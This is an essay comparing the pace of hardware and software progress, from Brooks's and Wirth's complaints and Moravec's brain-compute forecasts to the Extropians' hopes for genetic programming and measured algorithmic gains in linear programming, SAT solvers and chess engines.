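# Whether hardware improves faster than software, and whether genetic programming could close the gap

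## The claim that software lags behind hardware

Since the mid-twentieth century, computer hardware has improved at a pace few other technologies have approached. For decades, the amount of computation a fixed sum could buy doubled about every two years, and sometimes sooner. Since at least the 1980s, computer scientists have complained that software improves much more slowly, and a few have argued that it gets worse. People who forecast artificial intelligence took up the complaint because even a computer with the raw power of a human brain needs suitable software to do anything intelligent.

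Some people who thought software lagged behind hardware proposed evolving programs instead of writing them. Genetic programming starts with a population of computer programs and improves it over many generations by selection, mutation and recombination. An automatic test, called the fitness function, scores each program, and the score determines whether the program is used to produce the next generation. If this worked well enough, it would turn the chip industry's growing supply of cheap computation into software, which programmers do not supply in growing amounts.

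### Slow programmers and fat programs

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, gave the best-known version of this contrast in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He argued that software was improving at a normal pace and hardware was the anomaly, since no other technology in history had improved its price-performance by a factor of a million in 30 years, or 1.58 times a year. He attributed hardware's pace to the change in computer manufacturing from assembling parts to a process industry. He did not expect software to achieve even a twofold gain every two years.

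Brooks argued that programmers' productivity would not keep doubling as hardware performance did, and neither would the reliability or simplicity of their programs. He divided the difficulty of programming into accidents and essence. Accidents come from poor tools, such as having to write in machine code or wait hours for a test run. The essence is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its many different parts fit together. Better tools remove only accidents, which limits how much they can help. A programmer with a workstation ten times faster would still spend most of the day thinking. If accidents make up a share *a* of the work, removing all of them multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*), so output doubles if the share is a half and grows tenfold only if it is nine-tenths. Most observers credited high-level programming languages with raising productivity by a factor of five or more,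 so Brooks thought the biggest accidents had already been removed.

He also doubted "automatic programming", in which a machine writes the program from a statement of the problem. He thought that, outside a few well-defined fields such as sorting, someone also has to specify the method of solution. But he expected steady work on many fronts to bring a tenfold improvement. If that took a decade, software would improve by a factor of 1.26 a year, which is a respectable rate for most technologies but slow compared with computer chips.

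Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the language Pascal, made a different complaint in his 1995 paper *A Plea for Lean Software*. He recalled that about 25 years earlier a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory, and a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine code, into 32 kilobytes. Modern editors needed a hundred times as much memory for roughly the same job. Intel's 80x86 processors had become 335 times more powerful between 1978 and 1993, and Wirth thought that only such gains kept the new programs usable. The adage now known as Wirth's law says that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Wirth credited it to Martin Reiser and offered it half as a joke, as a law too general to prove or refute.

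The essay offers little evidence for the adage. It gives plenty of software sizes but no timings of the same task on an old system and a new one. It is stronger on causes. Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht showed that bloat was avoidable by writing Oberon, a complete system with a file system, a window display and a compiler, in about five person-years. Its core took up less than 200 kilobytes. Wirth blamed bloat on vendors who accepted every feature that customers asked for, deadlines that left no time to simplify, and a general belief that the next processor would make up for sloppy design.

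Five years later, in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software grows until it uses up every gain in processors and memory. (Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.) His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had once taken an hour, but after ten years, on a far better laptop, it had to run overnight. Part of the reason is that the disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it. Another part is that many methods need more than twice as many steps for a problem twice as large. If the number of steps grows with the square of the problem's size, a hundred times more data means 10,000 times more steps, so a machine a hundred times faster still takes a hundred times longer. Lanier's new laptop was doing more work than the old one, which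 makes it a poor test of whether software had got worse. Lanier admitted that he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

### Four meanings of software progress

Brooks and Wirth were talking about different things, so they could both be right or both be wrong. Wirth and Lanier meant how long users wait for everyday programs, which can get worse while everything else about software gets better. In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, a review written at Microsoft, Larus (2008) found that the minimum hardware recommended for Windows had grown at about the same rate as the number of transistors on a chip. New functions, concern for security and more convenient programming languages had absorbed much of the gain, though Larus could not say how much each had absorbed.

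Brooks meant the output of programmers, which he knew was hard to measure. When a company sells one program to a thousand customers instead of writing a thousand programs, its developers' productivity has in effect risen a thousandfold, even though they write code no faster.

Algorithm specialists tend to count the computation needed for a fixed task. A fall in that amount is algorithmic progress, and the time it takes to halve is the halving time. Suppose the task is to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. Reading from the top can take a million comparisons. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating takes about 20. In the worst case, this reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 50,000 on the same machine. Better compilers also reduce the work that a given program makes for the machine, but they don't change its method,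 which is where the large gains come from. Larus cites an estimate by Todd Proebsting that compiler improvements double a program's speed only every 18 years, or 4 per cent a year.

Software also improves when programs become able to do new tasks. The first dictation software that worked was plainly progress, but there was no earlier working program to compare it with, so the improvement has no natural rate.

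Of these four, only the computation needed for a fixed task can be compared directly with hardware, since both are measured in amounts of computation. Published figures often combine hardware and software gains. For instance, in *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result from language models falls five- to tenfold a year, but this decline reflects better chips, better algorithms and competition between sellers.

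### Moore's law and what a dollar buys

Claims about hardware progress are also ambiguous, because they can refer to transistor density or to processor speed. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that this was a statement about transistors. People came to use it for processor speed, and for a long time the difference hardly mattered, because smaller transistors also switch faster. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had 4,500 transistors and ran at 2 megahertz, or 2 million clock cycles a second. Its Core 2 Duo of 2006 had 291 million transistors and ran at 2.93 gigahertz, a clock speed nearly 1,500 times as fast.

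According to Larus, single processors improved by 40 to 50 per cent a year for three decades, until multicore chips, which carry several processors side by side, arrived in 2004. Transistor counts kept doubling, but faster clocks had begun to produce more heat than a chip could shed, so designers used the extra transistors to add processors. A program that works through one long sequence of steps gains little from additional processors, and programmers who wanted more speed now had to divide the work among them. This worsened the problem Wirth's adage describes, because inefficient software could no longer rely on the next chip to make it faster. AI was less affected, since brain-like computation, as Bostrom had already noted, divides easily among many moderately fast processors.

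For forecasts of AI, the useful version of the law is therefore hardware price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum buys after inflation. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023 (90 per cent interval 1.36 to 1.66). Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Growth was uneven. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years is a short period for establishing a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the computing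 performance, so it provides about 37 times as much performance for the money. Over nine years, that is also an improvement of 1.49 times a year.

These are theoretical peak speeds and purchase prices for the chip alone. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which draws on an Epoch dataset, likewise leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings.

Better chips are a small part of why AI models now use so much computation. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.43-fold a year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch measured for chips directly. The rest of the growth comes from developers spending more to buy more chips and run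 them for longer. Over six years, fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by more than 15,000, while chips improving 1.49-fold a year contribute a factor of only 11. A graph of training compute thus mostly shows growth in budgets, and it would be a mistake to compare it with software progress as evidence of how fast hardware improves. Growth in training compute may also slow sooner than chip improvement. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy.

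Some authors quote doubling times and others percentages or factors, so the rates are easier to compare as yearly factors. A quantity that doubles every *T* years is multiplied by 2^(1/*T*) each year, so a two-year doubling time gives a yearly factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. Halving times convert the same way. If the computation needed for a task halves every eight months (two-thirds of a year), the amount of that task a given machine can do is multiplied by 2^(3/2), or 2.83, each year. The doubling time in years for a yearly factor *g* is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of *g*.

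| Quantity | Rate as given | Times a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance, 30 years to 1986 (Brooks) | a million times in 30 years | 1.58 | 1.5 years |
| Power of Intel 80x86 processors, 1978–1993 (Wirth) | 335 times in 15 years | 1.47 | 1.8 years |
| Speed gained from better compilers (Larus) | doubling in 18 years | 1.04 | 18 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 49 per cent a year | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
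| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | fivefold a year | 5 | 5.2 months |

If hardware improves by a factor of 1.41 a year and methods improve by a factor of 2.83, the two factors multiply, so a fixed budget goes four times as far each year.

### A graph for hardware and a guess for software

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the worry about software was misplaced because AI had always been short of hardware. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at what it does best. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. His main example was computer vision, where a program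 could track a white line with 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), follow a road with 100 MIPS, and get a coarse sense of three-dimensional space with 1,000 MIPS. Faster machines also changed how people made the software. Programs that read printed text used hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers reached 10 MIPS, but learned typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS.

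To estimate how much more computing power was needed, Moravec started from the retina, whose function engineers had learned to imitate. It performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program uses about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec then graphed the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900 and extended the curve to predict that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s.

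Moravec attributes AI's slow decades to shrinking budgets that offset the gains from better chips. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he recalls that researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Because price-performance rose about as fast as budgets fell, their computers stayed at around 1 MIPS throughout.

In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress follows the computing power of the typical researcher, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. The list of vision milestones also can't separate the effect of better machines from that of better ideas, because the programs that ran at 100 MIPS came later than those that ran at 1 MIPS and benefited from both. Separating the two would require running old methods on new computers, or new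 methods on old ones.

In 1997, Bostrom accepted Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound of roughly 10^17 operations per second, based on 10^11 neurons, 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would pass the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

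Bostrom had no such calculation for software. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, through an understanding of how the brain learns and how it is wired at birth. He estimated that this would take fifteen years, which he called "a wild guess". In a 2000 postscript, he wrote that hardware was ahead of schedule and that software progress was harder to quantify.

The hardware forecasts held up well. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, within the period Bostrom had forecast. The $1,000 machine Moravec predicted, capable of 10^14 operations per second, also arrived roughly on time. Epoch's average for the end of 2025 is 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. If each operation works on 16-bit numbers, $1,000 buys about 9 × 10^13 operations per second, although no such chip is sold for $1,000 and real programs run well below peak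 speed. The record on software is less clear. In 2005 Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he gave less than even odds of superintelligence by 2033.

### The Extropians look for the missing software

The Extropians were enthusiasts for life extension, space settlement and thinking machines, and their mailing list was one place where such forecasts circulated. Bostrom announced Moravec's paper there in March 1998. On 4 August he posted questions and answers about superintelligence, saying that the hardware would come from Moore's law and the software from neuroscience, or possibly from genetic algorithms, which apply the same evolutionary idea to solutions of any kind. Three days later, in *Superintelligence Software*, a member who signed himself boogie woogie (1998) complained that everyone talked about computing power and nobody talked about programs. He summarized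 the plan as machines matching the brain, "AND THEN A MIRACLE OCCURS and we have the software".

A member called Jay replied that this had bothered him too. Hardware seemed predictable and on track, while the bugs in existing programs suggested that software would be the harder problem. He asked for "Morvec like graphs indicating the progress in SW algorithms", but none of the three replies contained one. He also supposed that some kind of self-generating software with evolutionary correction would be necessary, and asked if there was any progress on it. Daniel Ust (1998), in *Software quality & progress*, answered on 8 August that he thought genetic programming would lend itself to this, and that developers might also use the testing methods they already had. Brian Atkins went further the same day. He thought that writing such software from scratch seemed beyond human ability, and that the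 only path to human-level AI was to evolve it inside a totally realistic simulation, repeating the history of life at higher speed. The third reply, from J. Maxwell Legg, turned to the economics of Japan.

Neither Ust nor Atkins mentioned any program that evolution had produced, so their answers are best read as hopes. Eugene Leitl had explained the appeal on the list a month earlier, with evolvable circuits in mind. He argued that evolution removes the human programmer as the bottleneck because people only have to define fitness, which could be as informal as asking for a filet mignon. But Brooks held that the hardest part of making a program is deciding precisely what it should do, and defining a fitness function requires that decision. To evolve a mind, somebody would have to write a test that could distinguish a slightly better mind from a slightly worse one, many millions of times, without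 human supervision. Evolution might well save labour where such a test is easy to write, but nobody on the list explained how to write one for general intelligence.

Some people dissented at the time as well. Bryan Moss observed in July that genetic algorithms had had little success on large projects, let alone on minds. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, rejected evolution as a method and argued that somebody had to understand what the brain does and then program it deliberately. Two years later, in the same essay, Lanier raised a doubt about evolution itself. He wrote that germs adapt to new drugs quickly but would need a very long time to become owls. In every system he knew of, he said, the parts that could change quickly could not change very much.

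### Why the ratio matters to forecasts

Suppose that human-level AI needs a million times more computation than a laboratory can afford today. If hardware price-performance doubles every two years and nothing else changes, closing the gap takes 40 years. If the computation needed also halves every eight months, it takes 10 years. Both estimates depend on the assumption that a method exists which would work with enough computation, which boogie woogie called a miracle.

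*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines whether software will lag behind hardware. It considers an argument, found in Moravec and others, that computing power beyond that of the brain will become cheap within several decades, that somebody will then probably write the software within about two more decades, and that human-level AI should therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from cheap hardware to software. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), reports that better hardware was only weakly linked to better AI in many fields, though the link was real in chess, computer vision and a few others. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved comparably. Shulman and Sandberg's explanation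 was that the decisive ideas come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand can do in ten, because each experiment has to wait for the result of the last.

Shulman and Sandberg argued that how abruptly AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software holds it back. If hardware does, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so they will not be able to run many copies, and further growth will be only as fast as hardware improves. If software does, hardware will keep improving in the meantime. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the program arrives 20 years after a laboratory could first have afforded to run it, the same money will run about a thousand copies on the first day. They called this surplus a hardware overhang. Someone who expects the software to take longer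 should therefore also expect AI to arrive more suddenly. The argument may be too simple, because it treats the software as either missing or finished. If programs improve a little every year, people will use the spare hardware along the way, and the overhang will shrink.

Forecasters still argue over whether hardware or software will be the bottleneck, although some now expect software to improve faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a future in which AI systems that can do AI research improve their own algorithms on existing chips, faster than factories could add new ones. An obvious objection is that researchers, human or AI, need computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a version of this objection that uses a formula from economics. Under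 one plausible setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold.

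## Linear programming, satisfiability and chess programs

The most direct way to compare progress in hardware with progress in software is to run old and new programs on old and new computers. Suppose an old program takes 1,000 seconds on an old computer and 100 seconds on a new one, and a new program does the same job on the new computer in 5 seconds. The total speed-up of 200 is a hardware factor of 10 multiplied by an algorithm factor of 20, which measures algorithmic progress.

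Few tasks allow this test. It requires a task that people have used computers for over several decades, old programs that still run, and a clear way to tell whether a program has succeeded. Linear programming, satisfiability and chess come close enough to meeting these conditions that researchers have tried the test on all three.

### A problem that would have taken 82 years

A linear program is a problem of choosing many quantities at once, such as how much of each product a factory should make each week, so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost and the constraints must be weighted sums of the quantities. In symbols, a linear program minimizes *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* = *b*, with every quantity in the list *x* between a lower and an upper limit. In 1947, solving one with 77 variables and 9 constraints took 120 person-days.

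In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Designing a Digital Future*, which has a page headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". Martin Grötschel, an optimization specialist in Berlin, supplied its main example. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, one production planning model would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

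A 1,000-fold improvement in hardware over 15 years works out to 1.58 times a year (1,000^(1/15)), the same rate that Brooks gave for hardware in 1986. A 43,000-fold improvement in software over the same period works out to 2.04 times a year, so the computation that the model required halved roughly every 12 months. On this one problem, software improved faster than hardware, and together they made solving it 3.2 times faster each year.

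The famous figure of 82 years is probably an extrapolation. In *Linear Programming*, Robert Bixby (2022), who co-founded the company behind the commercial solver CPLEX, describes what looks like the original experiment. He ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 gigahertz Pentium 4, using a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, which gives a measured algorithm factor of about 43,500. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, a round estimate of the hardware factor, gives 82 years on a 1988 computer, which would probably not have had enough memory to load the model.

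The gain came largely from having more than one method to choose from. The oldest is the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides and many corners, and if a best solution exists, at least one corner is a best solution. The original, "primal" version moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as doing so improves the solution. The dual simplex method starts with a solution that would be optimal if it did not violate some constraints, and removes the violations one by one. Barrier methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the interior of the region instead of following its edges.

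An airline's fleet-assignment problem shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. The problem had only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, but in 1987 the first version of CPLEX ran on a Cray supercomputer for seven hours without finding even a starting solution. A later version, running on a single workstation, solved it in 27,765 seconds with the primal simplex method, 2,440 seconds with a basic dual simplex method and 1,400 seconds with a barrier method. Bixby then changed the dual method to take each step in the steepest direction, which cut its time to 273 seconds, a hundredfold gain over the primal method on the same computer. At the rate hardware was improving then, the same gain from faster processors would have taken ten years.

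### One model and the average model

The council's page used the example to support the claim that in many areas gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from processors. But it noted that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess is hard to quantify because it involves quality as much as running time. The Atlantic Council's *A World Run on Algorithms* (2013) cited the 43 million-fold improvement and concluded that algorithms in general had "far outstripped Moore's Law".

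The planning model is not a typical linear program either. Bixby estimates that from 1988 to 2004, linear programming algorithms improved by a factor of 3,300 and machines by a factor of 1,600. These are yearly factors of 1.66 and 1.59, so algorithms improved only slightly faster. On the planning model, algorithms improved 13 times as much as the average.

The difference is even clearer in the later years. Between the 1997 and 2003 versions of CPLEX, the planning model became about 90 times faster to solve. For 1997 to 2001, Bixby measured an average speed-up of 2.3 on 677 linear programs, though it was over 20 for models with more than 500,000 rows. Large, hard problems gain the most from a better method because they have more wasted steps to avoid. Lecturers also tend to choose these problems as examples because the gains are more striking.

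Bixby found no significant improvement in linear programming algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then roughly a threefold improvement on large models over the next seven years. If Grötschel had chosen 2004 to 2015 instead of 1988 to 2003, his example would have shown hardware improving faster than software.

### Problems that need whole numbers

Mixed-integer programs are linear programs in which some of the quantities have to be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. They are much harder to solve than ordinary linear programs. The standard approach, branch and bound, first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. If the answer includes 3.5 planes, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 3 planes and another with at least 4. It repeats this until it has solved each case or ruled it out because it can't beat the best solution found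 so far. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

Most of the improvement comes from examining fewer cases. Solvers simplify the problem before they start. They add constraints, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones, and they use quick heuristics to find good solutions early, which lets them discard more cases. Mathematicians had known about many of these ideas for decades. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) reports that plain branch and bound remained the state of the art in commercial programs until 1998, when developers began to use them. On one supply-chain problem, the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 cases in 3,466 seconds, while the 2007 version examined 12 cases in 0.63 seconds.

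Grötschel told the President's advisers that software had become about 30,000 times faster between 1991 and 2008. By 2017 Bixby put the gain since 1991 at over 1.3 million times, or about 1.8 times a year. He said that new software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a new computer, which implies that machines had improved by a factor of around 4,300 over the same period. The latest figure, which Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, takes from a talk by Bixby, is 6.4 million for 1991 to 2023, excluding hardware gains. That averages 1.63 times a year, but the increase from 1.3 million to 6.4 million corresponds to only about 1.3 times a year.

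Bixby calculated these totals by comparing each version of a solver with the one before it and multiplying the speed-ups together. The mathematician Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 67.9, whereas Bixby's method gives 29,530 for the same two versions.

The gap probably exists because the old solver usually failed to finish. Within 30,000 seconds, the 1991 version solved 15 per cent of the problems and the 2007 version solved 67 per cent. Counting an unfinished run as 30,000 seconds underestimates the speed-up, since the run might have needed years. Multiplying the speed-ups between successive versions avoids some of this error, but the result no longer describes any problem solved with both programs. The true average speed-up lies between 68 and 30,000 times, but it may not exist, because the old solver might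 never have finished some of the problems.

### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

The most careful direct comparison is by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran three commercial solvers from around 2001 and five from around 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. For every problem they kept the fastest time from each group, because someone with a hard problem would use whichever program suits it. They called this the "virtual best" solver. To measure hardware, they ran an unchanged old program on both the modern computer and an 870 megahertz Pentium III. The modern computer was about 20 times faster, with a range of 16 to 47 times across individual problems.

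On problems that both groups could solve within 24 hours, algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. Including the hardware factor, the total speed-ups were about 180 and 1,000. Over the 20 years, hardware improved by a factor of 1.16 a year, linear programming algorithms by 1.12 and mixed-integer algorithms by 1.22. Hardware improved slightly faster than linear programming algorithms but more slowly than mixed-integer ones, and all three rates were far below those of the 1990s.

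| Test | Period | Hardware, times a year | Algorithms, times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planning model (*Designing a Digital Future*) | 1988–2003 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| Linear programs, average (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| Linear programs solved by both old and new (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Mixed-integer programs, chain of versions (Grötschel) | 1991–2023 | not given | 1.63 |
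| Mixed-integer programs solved by both old and new (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1.16 | 1.22 |

The hardware column gives the speed of a computer on this kind of work, not hardware price-performance. The computer scientist Richard Lipton pointed out in *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) that the factor of 1,000 in Grötschel's example came mostly from higher clock rates. Koch, Ralphs and Shinano (2011), in *What could a million cores do to solve Integer Programs?*, date the end of the rise in clock rates to about 2006. Solvers make poor use of the extra processor cores that chipmakers have added since then. A large tree of cases is easy to divide among processors, but solvers have improved by making the tree smaller. Modern AI chips help even less. Graphics processors are best at dense blocks of arithmetic, but the tables of numbers in these problems are almost all zeros. As of 2020,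 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors. A dollar bought far more computation in 2020 than in 2001, but much of it was useless for linear programming.

The comparison also has flaws in the other direction, which may overstate software's progress. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight processor cores and kept the better result, but the old mixed-integer solvers could use only one. The factor of 50 therefore includes some gain from extra cores, which their hardware factor leaves out. One could credit that gain to hardware, since the old computer had no extra cores, or to software, since programmers had to redesign the solvers to use them. Developers had also spent years tuning the new solvers on the public collections that supplied the test problems, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate progress.

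But an average over problems that both groups could solve leaves out the largest gains. Of 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, the old solvers failed on 149 even with 24 hours on a modern computer. The new ones solved these in 104 seconds on average. The speed-up on the whole collection depends almost entirely on how one scores a failure. If a failure counts as the time limit, the speed-up is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If it counts as 100 times the 24-hour limit, the speed-up is 8,125. Koch and colleagues declined to choose among these numbers, and reported the factor of 50 and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

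They also describe how hard problems become easy. An unsolvable problem almost always becomes solvable through a better algorithm. Hardware and algorithms then both contribute until the problem counts as easy, after which most of the gains come from hardware. Faster computers alone rarely make new problems solvable. Only 14 of the test problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so even a computer 12 times faster would have let them solve few additional problems within two hours.

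### The time-leap challenge

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. Solvers of the early 1990s guessed a value for one variable, worked out what followed, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, solvers began to work out which combination of guesses had caused each contradiction and add a rule against it, so that they never repeated that combination elsewhere in the search.

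*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared two teams of solvers. Team SW consisted of solvers from 2016 and 2019, run on a computer from 1999 with a 467 megahertz Pentium III. Team HW consisted of solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003, run on a server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each team solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

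They also ran old solvers on the old computer and new solvers on the new one, so we can check whether hardware and software progress are separate.

| Problems solved by at least one of three solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

Starting from 87 solved problems, new solvers alone add 37 and a new computer alone also adds 37. Together they add 111, which is 37 more than the sum of the separate gains. For example, the winner of the 2019 solver competition solved 195 problems on the new computer, more than any other program, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the best old solver managed on new hardware. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines. The 1996 solver, by contrast, barely benefited from 20 years of hardware progress, going from 73 problems to 76. The ceiling of 200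 problems can distort such comparisons, but these results are a reason not to treat the hardware and algorithm factors as independent.

The result also depended on the starting date. Fichte and colleagues left out most of the solvers they tried from before the learning era, because these could solve fewer than 20 of the problems even on the new hardware. If the contest had begun a few years earlier, with those programs on Team HW, new software would have won easily.

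SAT solvers improved throughout the last three decades, though more slowly towards the end. In *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) set out to refute the claim, made by some specialists, that the field had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. They repaired old solvers, which took nearly 10,000 lines of patches, and ran competition winners from three decades on identical hardware. On the 400 problems of the 2022 competition, a solver from 1997 solved 7, one from 2001 solved 47, one from 2008 solved 190 and one from 2021 solved 284.

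But the ranking depends on the problems. The 2023 winner solved 285 of that year's 400 problems, against 256 for the best of the older solvers. On the 2022 problems it solved 272, fewer than the solver from 2021. Competitors submit some of the test problems themselves, and Biere and colleagues ask whether the teams had submitted problems that favoured their own techniques. These counts also can't be converted into yearly rates of speedup and compared with those for hardware. A solver that handles six times as many problems as an older one might be a thousand times faster, since the remaining problems are harder.

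### Old and new chess engines

Progress in chess is instead measured in Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from results against other rated players. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 10 to 1. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how much of the progress in chess programs, or engines, would remain on 1990s computers. He proposed comparing the winner of the 1995 computer championship with a recent champion, but for the tests on old hardware, using whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny machine. Otherwise, the test could penalize a modern engine just for being designed for a bigger computer, as happened to the SAT champion.

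The LessWrong forum user hippke tried several versions of the test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The first matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, with the modern engine Stockfish on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This shows that chess algorithms improved a great deal, but not by how much, because Rebel 6 never scored.

A comparison over a shorter period, between Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, worked better. Each program was given the computing power of a processor that cost less than $1,000 in its year. The 2013 processor could examine 10 million positions a second and the 2021 one 78 million, so speed grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. By hippke's estimate, better algorithms accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the gain in rating and faster hardware for the rest. Because the budget was roughly fixed, this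 test comes closer than the solver tests to comparing software progress with hardware price-performance.

Those percentages are shares of rating points, however, and doubling an engine's speed adds fewer points the faster it already is. Doubling can add about 300 points when an engine can examine only a few thousand positions per move, but less than 80 at a few million. The share that hardware can explain therefore shrinks as the period gets longer, so hippke decided that no fixed percentage was a good answer. A 1996 program on a 2021 computer would already be so fast that extra speed would hardly help.

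### Surveys of many algorithms

Many people compete to write the fastest programs for linear programming, SAT and chess, so these areas may have progressed faster than others. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), by Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers a wider range: satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes linear programming) and machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and looked fairly smooth on the scale of years. Her data were often noisy, and she too chose areas where someone had kept records.

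Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson tried to avoid that selection in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used textbooks and research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each consisting of all the known algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. They compared formulas for how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, rather than timing programs. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved so much that they made it practical to solve problems of sizes that had been impractical before. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware.

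The share varies because a better algorithm saves more on larger problems. If one algorithm needs *n*² steps and a newer one needs *n* log₂ *n*, the newer one takes about 100 times fewer steps when *n* is a thousand and about 50,000 times fewer when *n* is a million. Whether the same discovery outweighs a decade of hardware progress can therefore depend on the size of the user's problem.

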